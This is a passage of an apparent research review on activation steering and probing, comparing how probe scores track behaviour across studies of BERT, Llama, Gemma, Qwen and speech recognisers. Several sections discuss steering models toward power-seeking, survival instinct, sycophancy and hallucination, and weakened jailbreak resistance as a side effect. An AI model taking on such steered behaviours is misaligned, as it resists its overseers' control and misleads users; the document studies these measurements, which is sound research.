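This supports the use of validation probes, with two reservations. First, part of the pattern is expected because the methods have different aims. Perfectly changing the grammatical number would bring accuracy close to zero, while perfectly removing it would leave BERT guessing at about 50%. Second, no later layers come between the final-layer activation and the output, so a probe and the model's behaviour should agree most easily there. The gradient methods could lower accuracy as much as AlterRep did, but only at strengths beyond their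 most reliable settings, where selectivity was much lower. A large change in the answers therefore doesn't show that the intervention was selective.

The ranking also depended on the layer. The three gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. PGD and FGSM achieved the best overall balance of completeness and selectivity, at layer 4. Since researchers usually steer in the middle layers with a single fixed vector, AlterRep's good final-layer result may not carry over to their experiments.

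### What perfect completeness means when a method optimises a probe

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. The paper introduced Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), which uses the model's own output layer instead of a probe. For "The key ___ on the table", HDMI takes the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" and moves the activation along the gradient of this difference. At the final layer, the gradient is the output weights for "are" minus those for "is", so HDMI there amounts to additive steering with a vector that depends only on the two words.

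These are their results on the verb-agreement sentences, in the order completeness / selectivity / reliability:

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 / 0.65 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.32 / 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 / 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 1.00 / 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 / 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.53 / 0.61 |

AlterRep had the highest completeness in both models, but in Pythia it changed the non-target reading by about two thirds of the largest possible amount on average.

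Khorasani and colleagues also used CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that each differ in one grammatical property. On one of its subject-verb agreement tests, FGSM had a completeness of 1.00 in both models. FGSM and PGD come from research on adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input so that a classifier mislabels it. Here they change an activation until a probe for the target property produces the desired output. As with K-Steering, the separate probe used to evaluate the result may make the same errors as the probe that guided the change. A completeness of 1.00 could therefore mean that the property changed, or that an attack on one probe also caused an error in the other.

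The separate probe is still a real test because methods can fail it. On a CausalGym test of subordinate clauses with prepositional phrases, FGSM had a completeness of 1.00 in Llama but only 0.13 in Pythia. The probes that guided the interventions were only about 70% accurate on some of the Pythia tests, so changing such a probe's output might not have moved the property very far.

HDMI avoids this problem because no probe guides it, and it scored 1.00 on most of the CausalGym tests. But for these scores to show that the target property changed, the validation probe must measure something other than the next word. The model computes its next-word prediction from the final-layer activation. If it nearly always chooses the right verb form, a probe trained to detect the subject's number could instead be detecting the form of the upcoming verb. HDMI changes the verb form by design, so it would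 have high completeness even if it changed nothing else about how the model represents the subject.

One of their comparisons fits this explanation. When they raised the logit of the wanted verb in Llama without lowering that of the original verb, completeness fell from 0.94 to 0.74 while selectivity stayed at 0.81. The score apparently depended on the relative logits of the two verbs, although a less effective intervention might also have scored lower if the probe was responding to the subject. Making the labels independent would require many sentences in which the model chooses the wrong verb form. Applying the probe at an earlier layer or at the subject itself would be easier. Khorasani and colleagues evaluated HDMI only with validation probes on the altered activation, not with the text the model then generated.

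Some selectivity scores are also less informative than they look. On four CausalGym tests, every method had a selectivity of exactly 1.00 in both models. The non-target property was the type of preposition near the verb. If all the sentences in those tests had the same value for that property, such as no preposition, the probe could always give the same answer, and no intervention would appear to affect the property.

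### Reading the answer instead of the reasoning

A probe's score can also reflect the model's choice of answer rather than the reasoning behind it. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studies this problem in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model had to say whether a statement follows from a premise ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). For example, "Alice is married to Alice" conflicts with "Alice is married to Bob". The model almost always answered "entailment" and missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test.

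Yuan and Vlachos trained probes to tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, but they warn that such a probe may detect which answer the model has committed to rather than whether it is correct. On a contradiction item, the correct answer is "contradiction" and the incorrect one is "entailment", so a probe can predict correctness just by detecting the answer word. They don't test the probe for this directly, and their evidence concerns a steering vector with the same flaw.

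The vector was the mean difference between 100 contradiction items that the model answered correctly, with worked examples in the prompt, and 100 that it answered incorrectly. The correct answers were all "contradiction" and the incorrect ones "entailment", so the vector also contained the difference between saying those two words. Balancing the data would have required entailment items that the model wrongly called contradictions, but the model made very few such errors.

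Steering at layer 13 corrected the model's errors but also caused new ones. When Yuan and Vlachos steered only on the types of question that the model had been getting wrong, it got them all right. They then steered on 500 entailment items, of which the model had previously answered 99.6% correctly. Accuracy fell to 40.4%, and all 298 wrong answers were "contradiction". A vector built from the model's failures on MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentences, had a similar effect, reducing accuracy to 35.4% on items where the model had previously scored at least 95%.

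The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label, so the two could be steered separately. Steering only at the final label produced the full improvement on contradictions, while steering only during the reasoning produced none. The vector therefore changed the answer word without fixing the reasoning before it. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the logits of the answer words, without changing the activations, gave the same accuracy as steering.

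Some of the paper's other evidence is less clear. Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength restored the contradictions without harming the entailments. But they report an accuracy of 1.00 at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, and 0.68 at 1.5, the strength they chose. An appendix says the perfect scores are for contradiction items, but the unsteered accuracy in the same column, 0.696, matches the accuracy on the full set. If the perfect scores also cover the full set, weaker steering fixed the contradictions without harming the entailments, and the collapse to 40.4% came partly from steering too hard. The comparison between the label and the reasoning is stronger evidence, because it shows where the vector had its effect.

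A researcher could adapt their main test to power-seeking by applying the vector while the model answers questions in which the director offers something that gives the model no power, such as a new newsletter template. If the model accepted these offers more often too, that would suggest that the vector promotes acceptance in general. Questions in which the director asks for the bank account back would distinguish the two explanations more clearly, because a power-seeking vector should make the model refuse more often, while a vector that promotes acceptance should make it agree more often.

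## Does a higher probe score mean the behaviour changed?

A probe score can rise sharply while behaviour barely changes. Bourrel and colleagues steered three speech-recognition models and measured both probe scores and transcription errors in the same runs. In the Wav2Vec2 run described earlier, the shift was almost complete at the next layer but had vanished by the last, and the model made slightly more errors. In a HuBERT run, the target rate rose only from 2.78% to 47.22%, yet errors fell more than in any other run selected for a closer look.

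### Probe scores and transcription errors

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than others. If a model represents a speaker's group in its activations, steering recordings from a higher-error group toward a lower-error one might reduce the mistakes. Bourrel and colleagues tried this with sex, age, and accent or native language. They used recordings from Common Voice, which volunteers contribute to, and the Speech Accent Archive, in which every speaker reads the same English passage. They added either a mean difference or a probe's weights to one layer's activations at every time step. They steered only recordings from the higher-error group, so the method requires knowing each speaker's group in advance.

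Their behavioural measure was the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, missing and extra words, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. The table shows four runs in which they compared this measure with the target rate at the next layer. The last column divides the change in errors by the original gap between the two groups. Closing the whole gap would mean that the model made no more errors on the steered group than on the other.

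| Run | Recordings | Target rate | Errors before steering | Change in errors (points) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, male to female | 779 | 5.52% to 99.87% | 12.81% | −0.237 | 31% |
| HuBERT, teens to forties | 263 | 17.87% to 98.48% | 27.62% | −0.440 | 4% |
| HuBERT, Spanish to English | 36 | 2.78% to 47.22% | 11.96% | −0.684 | 8% |
| Wav2Vec2, male to female | 779 | 8.09% to 99.87% | 36.76% | +0.118 | −3% |

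In the first three rows, a smaller shift in the probe came with a larger reduction in errors, but the choice of groups partly explains this pattern. Whisper's error rate was only 0.76 points higher for men than for women, so even complete success could not have reduced its errors by much more than that. Whisper's improvement was the largest as a share of the gap. The Spanish result is also small in absolute terms, since steering reduced the errors from 297 to 280 across 2,484 words (36 recordings of a 69-word passage).

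The two runs that reached 99.87% had opposite results, possibly because of what happened at later layers. In Whisper, the shift lasted to the last layer. In the HuBERT age run, the average target probability at the last layer was 0.696, compared with 0.324 without steering. Errors fell in both runs but not in Wav2Vec2, where the shift disappeared. Three runs are too few to establish a rule, but a probe score near the output may be a better guide to behaviour than one next to the intervention, where much of the rise follows arithmetically from the intervention itself. This would fit Canby and colleagues' finding that BERT's answers changed most when interventions on its final layer moved the probe readings most.

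The safer reading of the Wav2Vec2 run is that an almost complete shift at the next layer produced no detectable benefit, not that steering did harm. Bourrel and colleagues resampled the recordings 2,000 times to see how much the result depended on which ones they had. About 86% of the resamples showed no improvement, but the 95% interval includes zero, so the increase in errors could be noise.

The favourable results are also weaker evidence than they appear. Bourrel and colleagues searched over models, datasets, pairs of groups, layers and strengths, then repeated 22 of the settings, most of which had looked promising. Errors fell in 18 of the 22, and in nine of these the interval for the change lay entirely below zero, but no reduction reached 0.7 points. The researchers did not hold out a set of recordings to correct for this selection, and they did not systematically test random directions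 in the final runs. Some of the small gains might therefore be due to luck or to the general effect of disturbing the activations.

The speech recognition results are also limited as evidence about power-seeking. The probe detected the speaker's group, such as sex or accent, while the behavioural measure was transcription accuracy. The experiment therefore tested whether changing one property would improve a different one that researchers hoped was connected to it. With power-seeking, the probe's label and the behaviour are meant to be the same thing, so the connection may be closer.

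Bourrel and colleagues also checked whether steering works best at the layers where a probe is most accurate. For sex in Whisper, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the best error reduction at each layer was 0.004 with mean-difference steering. The most accurate probe was at layer 9, and steering was most effective at layer 23. Steering along the probe's weights gave a correlation of −0.29, which was not statistically significant. For age in HuBERT, the correlations were 0.64 on Common Voice with the mean difference and 0.51 on the Speech Accent Archive with probe weights. In the Common Voice test, the best layer was 13 for probing and 12 for steering. Probe accuracy would therefore have been a good guide to the steering layer for age in HuBERT but useless for sex in Whisper.

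### Choosing a layer by how well the classes separate

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested a related guide in language models, the discriminability index $d'$ from the discussion of overshoot. It measures how well the two classes separate when projected onto the line through their averages. Computing it requires no further model runs, because the researcher has already collected the necessary activations when building the steering vector.

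Hundia and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B toward five behaviours from the multiple-choice tests of Panickssery and colleagues. For each behaviour, they used 300 questions to build the vector, 50 to choose the settings and 50 to test the result. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 steered runs. Trying the five strengths only at the layer with the highest $d'$ takes five runs and recovered a median of 83% of the full search's improvement. Trying them at the three layers with the highest $d'$ takes 15 runs and recovered a median of 97%.

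The second figure depends on measuring behaviour, because the model's answers to the 50 selection questions are used to choose which of the three layers to keep. Some results were also poor, which the median doesn't show. In five of the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the three layers recovered at most three quarters of the improvement. In one of those five, steering Llama toward sycophancy slightly lowered its sycophancy rate, from 0.86 to 0.82.

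It is also unclear how much of the success is due to $d'$. In Llama and Qwen, the best layer was between 11 and 18 for every behaviour except sycophancy in Llama. Three layers picked at random from that range might have done nearly as well, and testing this would show how much $d'$ adds.

### Reading individual outputs

The same projection might also show whether steering worked on a particular question. Hundia and colleagues steered at the layer with the highest $d'$ and kept the model's output. They then ran the question and output through the unsteered model and projected the new activation onto the line. If the activation's coordinate $c$ was positive, meaning it fell on the behaviour's side of the midpoint, they predicted that the behaviour was present. Because this is a replay of the kind described earlier, the steering vector does not directly add to the reading.

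They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $FP$ count correct and incorrect predictions that the behaviour is present, and $TN$ and $FN$ count correct and incorrect predictions that it is absent. Accuracy would be misleading here. If steering produces the behaviour on 45 of 50 questions, always predicting the behaviour is 90% accurate but fails to identify the 5 questions where it is absent.

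The table gives the multiple-choice results at the highest-$d'$ layer, in the order Gemma / Llama / Qwen. "Myopic reward" means preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

| Behaviour | Highest $d'$ across models | Matching answers, before to after steering | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | 7.6–10.0 | 0.24 to 0.98 / 0.68 to 0.86 / 0.34 to 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.92 / 1.00 |
| Corrigibility | 5.0–6.0 | 0.44 to 0.84 / 0.86 to 1.00 / 0.32 to 0.78 | 1.00 / 1.00* / 0.95 |
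| Hallucination | 5.0–6.0 | 0.32 to 0.72 / 0.36 to 0.48 / 0.28 to 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 0.96 |
| Survival instinct | 1.7–1.9 | 0.68 to 0.80 / 0.46 to 0.78 / 0.48 to 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.22 |
| Sycophancy | 2.0–2.5 | 0.54 to 0.76 / 0.86 to 0.82 / 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.06 / −0.07 / 0.11 |

*Every answer matched the behaviour, so the MCC is undefined and this is the accuracy.

The projection identified nearly every answer correctly where $d'$ was 5 or more, but did little better than guessing where $d'$ was 2.5 or less. Steering could still work at low $d'$. Steering raised Llama's rate of survival-instinct answers by 32 percentage points and its rate of hallucinated answers by only 12, although hallucination had a much higher $d'$. A researcher relying on the projection would have missed much of the change in survival instinct.

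The high agreement is also of limited use, because in a multiple-choice test the researcher already knows which answer the model gave, and the projection uses the activation at that answer's letter. The agreement shows that the unsteered model represents the two answers differently, and the vector was built from that difference. High agreement would be more useful in free text, where someone would otherwise have to grade each response.

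Hundia and colleagues also tested free text, using GPT-4o-mini to judge 32 responses for each model and behaviour. They built vectors in three ways, from the average over response tokens, the last response token, and the last token before the response. Choosing among the top three layers still worked well, recovering medians of 100%, 90% and 99% respectively. Classifying individual responses did not work well. In 12 of the 45 combinations of model, behaviour and vector, every response showed the behaviour, so the MCC was undefined. Only two of the other 33 values exceeded 0.36, which is about the highest that chance alone would usually produce with so few responses.

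Good separation in training did not prevent this. The vectors from the last token before the response had $d'$ values between 5.2 and 29.3, but Hundia and colleagues had to test them on activations from the response itself, since a token before the response can't contain information about how it turned out. For the other two kinds of vector, the cut-off at zero may be part of the problem. Across all three kinds, eight of the 33 values are exactly 0.00, which standard software returns if every response falls on the same side of the cut-off. The projection might still rank responses in roughly the right order, which could be checked with the AUROC because it needs no cut-off.

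### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

The projection comes from unsteered examples of the behaviour, so it contains no information about the outcome of steering. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a predictor on steered activations labelled with the outcome of steering.

They steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters toward 150 concepts, which ranged from using emojis to answering as a lawyer would. Using 50 prompts, 45 steering strengths for mean-difference vectors and 18 for probe weights, they generated about 1.4 million responses. GPT-5-nano sorted these into three classes. An under-steered response is coherent but lacks the concept, a successful one answers the prompt and includes the concept, and an over-steered one no longer answers the prompt coherently. For example, an over-steered response to "What is machine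 learning?" might be a long row of emojis if the concept is emojis. On a sample of 600 responses, the labels agreed closely with human ratings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

As steering strength increased, successful responses became more common, then rarer once over-steering began. The probe's logit at the steered layer rises steadily with strength, so it can't show this turning point. Averaged over all strengths, 11% to 23% of responses succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. The useful range of strengths also varied between concepts and, to a lesser extent, between prompts.

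To predict the outcome early, Fan and colleagues generated the first few tokens with steering and then ran the unsteered model over the same tokens. They compared the two sets of activations at the first, second, fourth and sixth tokens and at seven layers, from the steered layer to 15 layers later. For each pair of activations, they computed quantities such as the distance between them and the cosine between their difference and the steering vector. A set of decision trees used these quantities, the steering strength and the length of the steering vector to predict the outcome.

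The table gives macro-F1 scores for mean-difference steering, in the order Qwen / Gemma / Llama. F1 combines the share of a class that the predictor finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the three classes.

| Information given to the predictor | New prompts, familiar concepts | New concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.80 / 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.69 / 0.72 |
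| Comparisons of activations at each token and layer | 0.76 / 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Strength and vector length only | 0.70 / 0.68 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.52 / 0.64 |

For concepts seen in training, much of the predictor's success didn't depend on activations. In Llama, it scored 0.78 using only two numbers known before the model ran, and 0.80 using all its inputs. This is probably because vector length differs between concepts, so the predictor can use it to identify a concept and match it to the steering strengths that worked in training. This doesn't help with new concepts, where adding activations improves predictions substantially. These results are the best evidence here that activations after steering contain information about whether the steering will succeed.

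The direction in which steering moved the activations was more informative than the distance, and the first two tokens provided more than three quarters of the predictive information for mean-difference steering. The predictor recognised 87% to 93% of over-steered responses but mistook 20% to 37% of successful ones for under-steered. It was therefore good at detecting that the text would break down but less good at detecting whether the concept would appear, which is what probe scores are supposed to indicate.

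Fan and colleagues also tried an ordinary linear probe on a single steered activation, again training it to predict the outcome. With the best token and layer for each case, it was competitive with the full predictor on familiar concepts. On new concepts, its macro-F1 fell by 9 to 13 points and it usually did worse than the full predictor. A linear probe can therefore predict whether steering will succeed, but this one was trained on thousands of steered responses with known outcomes. Unsteered examples of power-seeking don't provide that information when used to train a probe.

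The predictor still makes a search more efficient. Fan and colleagues used it to rank the possible strengths for each prompt and concept, then generated full responses for up to 20 of them, stopping when the judge found a success. This achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. As with $d'$, an internal measure narrowed the options before a behavioural measure was used to choose among them.

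### A case where the reading gave no guidance

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested whether a probe that detects which answers are going wrong also shows where steering can help. The test used Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions and focused on "overthinking" errors, in which the model got a question wrong after a long chain of reasoning despite answering it correctly in at least six of ten sampled attempts.

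A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, which is weak because always guessing "other" would score 66.7%. The abstract reports the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, but the main results report a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Liu then tried 29 versions of steering with fixed linear vectors, and none reliably improved accuracy on the test set of 1,273 questions. Across individual questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002 ($p = 0.97$). The same set-up could make the model refuse more borderline requests, from 4 to 9 out of 50 at one setting, so the code did not seem to be at fault.

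The near-zero correlation means that the probe's confidence did not usefully predict which questions would benefit from steering. It does not show whether a larger rise in the score brings a larger improvement, because it was calculated from the score itself, not the change in the score. A probe this weak would also obscure any real relationship. The finding is good evidence against using this probe to decide when to steer, but much weaker evidence about accurate probes.

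Another of Liu's experiments bears more directly on the idea of a target region. Liu trained a small nonlinear network to move overthinking activations toward the average activation of correct answers. The network halved their distance from that average, from 3.64 to 1.80, as expected, since it was trained to minimise that distance. Accuracy on the test set rose by 2.8 points, to 69.7%. That gain is not trivial, given that a majority vote among ten sampled answers gained 7.4 points. But while the network corrected 140 answers, it also made 104 correct answers wrong.

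### What to measure in the output

For the power-seeking questions, the basic measures are the share of power-seeking answers and the probability the model assigns to them. The researcher should also count how many answers switch in each direction, because opposite switches can cancel out in the total. In three conditions that Liu examined in full, steering had two effects that an accuracy figure does not reveal. It changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, and the changes tended to favour one answer letter.

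Answers that fit neither option need a separate category. On some of the myopic-reward questions, unsteered Gemma produced "As", probably the start of "As a large language model", instead of a letter. Under steering it chose A or B. Some of its rise from 0.24 to 0.98 may therefore come from the model answering more often. The same could happen with power-seeking if the unsteered model declines to answer questions about taking control of a bank account.

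Free-text responses have to be scored by a judge, and judges make mistakes. Hundia and colleagues give an example in which strong steering made Gemma repeat one phrase over and over, yet the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the response +3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5. To avoid counting such failures as successes, they had the judge rate fluency separately and excluded any setting at which four or more of the 32 responses were not fluent. In another example, the unsteered model declined to choose between a small reward now and a larger one in a year. This should have scored 0, for no clear stance, but the judge gave it −5, the score for a strong long-term preference. The steered response scored +5, so the measured change was twice as large as it should have been. Errors like these also limit the comparisons of classifiers with judges in the K-Steering and Curveball experiments.

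An exact count can also mislead because it gives equal weight to changes that matter differently to a reader. In the Wav2Vec2 run, steering turned "Berlin work" into "Berlinwork". In another run, it corrected "pad style" to the place name "Padstow". Each change makes a difference of two errors in the word error rate, although a reader would barely notice the removed space and might be lost without the correct place name.

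The researcher also needs to know what else changed. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, using 15 measures that include mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. For free text, a judge rated how clearly each response expressed the target concept ($C$), how relevant it was to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$), each from 0 to 2. They combined the ratings as

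$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

and set $O$ to zero if any rating was zero. A fluent response that fully expresses the concept but is only loosely relevant, with ratings of 2, 1 and 2, scores 1.5. One that ignores the instruction scores nothing, however strongly it expresses the concept.

Side effects generally grew as the target concept became stronger. Any activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written for that purpose also caused more side effects on average. A prompt is therefore a useful baseline for any behavioural result. If an instruction to seek power changes the answers as much as the steering vector does, with fewer side effects, the vector may still be of scientific interest but is hard to recommend as a tool.

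Behaviour should also be tested on more than one kind of input. Yang and colleagues built mean-difference vectors and tested them on instructions in English, then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller Gemma model, steering raised concept expression by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. But relevance fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. Measuring only concept expression would have suggested that steering worked as well in the other languages as in English.

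An average of side effects can also hide a large change in one of them. Yang and colleagues' main comparison weights eleven measures equally. If a method halved resistance to jailbreaks, lowering that measure from 1 to 0.5, and left the other ten unchanged, the average side effect would rise by only 0.045. Someone who plans to deploy the model should look at each measure separately.

### Four combinations of score and behaviour

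Measuring both the probe score and the behaviour gives four possible results for a steering run. In the Whisper run, the score rose and the behaviour improved slightly. In the Wav2Vec2 run, the score rose at the next layer with no detectable improvement in behaviour. It is less familiar for behaviour to change while the score does not, but Liu cites work by Nadaf (2026) in which steering worked on properties that probes could not decode. In the survival-instinct results, the answers also changed under steering, but the projection barely separated them.

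Each result has several possible explanations. In the table, "changed" means that the behaviour moved toward the target by more than chance would explain.

| Probe score | Behaviour | Possible explanations | Checks that help to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Changed | The model uses what the probe detects. The vector affected the probe and the answers by separate routes. The probe responded to the new words in the text. A large disturbance changed both. | Repeat the reading on fixed text. Compare with random vectors of the same length. Use probes for likely correlates. |
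| Rose | Did not change | The rise was only the part that arithmetic guarantees. Later layers cancelled the shift. The probe detects information that the model does not use. The behavioural measure was too coarse, or opposite changes cancelled out. | Subtract the guaranteed part and read the probe at later layers. Look at answer probabilities and count switches in each direction. |
| Did not rise | Changed | The vector acted along directions that the probe ignores. The probe separates the classes poorly. Its probability was already close to 1. The judge mistook broken text for the behaviour. | Use logits, and check the probe's accuracy on steered runs. Read a sample of the outputs. |
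| Did not rise | Did not change | The steering was too weak, or at the wrong layer or position. The vector does not represent the behaviour. The code did not apply the vector. | Try other strengths and layers. Use the same code to steer a behaviour known to respond, such as refusal. |

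## Why can a direction predict a behaviour without controlling it?

An accurate probe can give a poor steering vector. Some of the probe's weights may improve its accuracy only by cancelling noise, and the model's later layers may barely respond to a direction even if it separates the classes well.

### Filters and patterns

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first averages 2 for power-seeking answers and −2 for other answers, but it also rises when the question has formal wording. The second coordinate depends only on formality and has the same average in both classes, so it can't predict power-seeking by itself. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4:

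$$\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu \propto \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best probe subtracts the second coordinate because this removes most of the effect of formality from the first. If the activations follow bell curves, the probe is right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for the first coordinate alone. Its weights point 39 degrees away from the mean difference.

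The weights are a filter that combines the coordinates to separate the classes and discount noise. The mean difference is a pattern, the direction along which the classes differ. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern. Here, $\Sigma(5, -4)^\top = (9, 0)^\top$, which is parallel to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker cite brain-imaging work by Haufe and colleagues (2014) for the general relationship.

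Suppose the model's answer depends only on the first coordinate. Moving an activation one unit along the mean difference raises that coordinate by 1. Moving it one unit along the filter raises that coordinate by 0.78 and lowers the formality coordinate by 0.62. The mean difference therefore has a 28% larger effect on the answer than the filter does, even though moving along the filter raises the probe's logit 28% more.

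Which direction steers better depends on the later layers, so the statistics of the activations aren't enough to tell and we have to run the model. If those layers also subtracted formality before computing an answer, the filter would be the better steering direction.

### From the discriminant to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family of directions between the two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

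where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the number added to every variance. They rescaled each direction to length 1. A small $\lambda$ leaves the noise correction in place, while a large one swamps the covariance and brings the direction close to the mean difference. In the formality example, $w_\lambda$ is proportional to $(5 + \lambda, -4)$. Its angle to the mean difference is 39 degrees at $\lambda = 0$, 22 degrees at $\lambda = 5$ and 4 degrees at $\lambda = 50$. They measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate, which is 5 in the example.

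The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer a little before the middle of each, and tested two concepts. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of a true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, the model read the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words.

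As in their abstention experiment, they compared directions at an equal side effect on neutral text. They measured it over a set $N$ of 200 sentences $x$, as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-word probabilities without steering, $p_0$, and with it, $p_T$,

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{x \in N} \sum_i p_0(i \mid x) \ln \frac{p_0(i \mid x)}{p_T(i \mid x)}$$

which is zero when steering leaves the predictions unchanged. For each direction, they estimated the steering effect at the strength that produced the same small $K$.

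Every direction in the family raises a discriminant's score at the steered layer, as the earlier arithmetic showed for the mean difference, so that score could not have identified the best direction for steering, but the measured effects did. The last two columns of the table compare the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ with the mean difference, whose effect is set to 1. "Matched texts" refers to a second run in which the probe and the steering used the same prompt format.

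| Concept and model | Best $\lambda$ for probing | Best $\lambda$ for steering | Effect at $\lambda = \tau$ | Effect at $\lambda = \tau$, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
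| Sentiment, Qwen | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six cases, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. So for truthfulness, the mean difference steered much better than the best probes, even though it was worse at detection.

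The filter-and-pattern account predicts the truthfulness results fairly well. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour. For Llama, this predicts relative effects of 0.38, 0.74 and 0.96 at $\tau$, $10\tau$ and $100\tau$, and the measured values were 0.21, 0.74 and 1.00. The account does worse for Gemma. It predicts 0.53 at $10\tau$, but the measured value was 1.07, so other parts of the push evidently mattered.

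They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model for both concepts, and the steering optimum lay closer to the mean difference than the probing optimum in 59 of the 60 combinations. They treated all directions within about one standard error of the best as tied, and counted a combination if the tied set for steering lay further toward the mean difference than the tied set for probing, even if the two sets overlapped. The sets did not overlap in 55 combinations. The 60 combinations are not independent tests, because they come from only six pairings of model and concept.

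The position of the steering optimum is much less stable than the separation. With the original texts, intermediate directions steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The comparison direction looked stronger in Gemma (1.30 in the table) mainly because changing the prompt format reduced the mean difference's own effect on truthfulness from 0.56 to 0.19. The results support checking a probe direction before steering with it, but they don't show that the mean difference is always the best choice.

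The probes in this study also came from a formula, whereas most researchers train theirs. On separable data, a probe trained with logistic regression may approach the maximum-margin direction discussed earlier, which does not necessarily belong to the family, so the exact optimum may not apply to trained probes. The effects are changes in answer margins and word probabilities, so some may have been too small to change what the model would write.

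### Directions that later layers ignore

A direction can also fail to control a behaviour because the rest of the network is insensitive to it. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) break the effect of a small push into three factors. They represent a concept as a set of tokens that express it and measure the change in those tokens' total probability.

Suppose a push $v$ changes the output logits by $\Delta z$. For a small push, $\Delta z \approx Jv$, where the matrix $J$ holds the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. The probability of token $i$ then changes by about

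$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z})$$

where $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average logit change, weighted by the token probabilities. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than this average. Let $r_i$ be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives the covariance between $r$ and $\Delta z$, which is a product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

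$$\sum_i r_i\,\Delta p_i \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

Shafran and Geva call the factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. Responsiveness depends on how probable the concept already is. If the power-seeking answer has a probability of 0.1, responsiveness is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3$, but at a probability of 0.001 it is only about 0.03. The same vector would then have about a tenth of the effect if the other factors stayed the same. Alignment is whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

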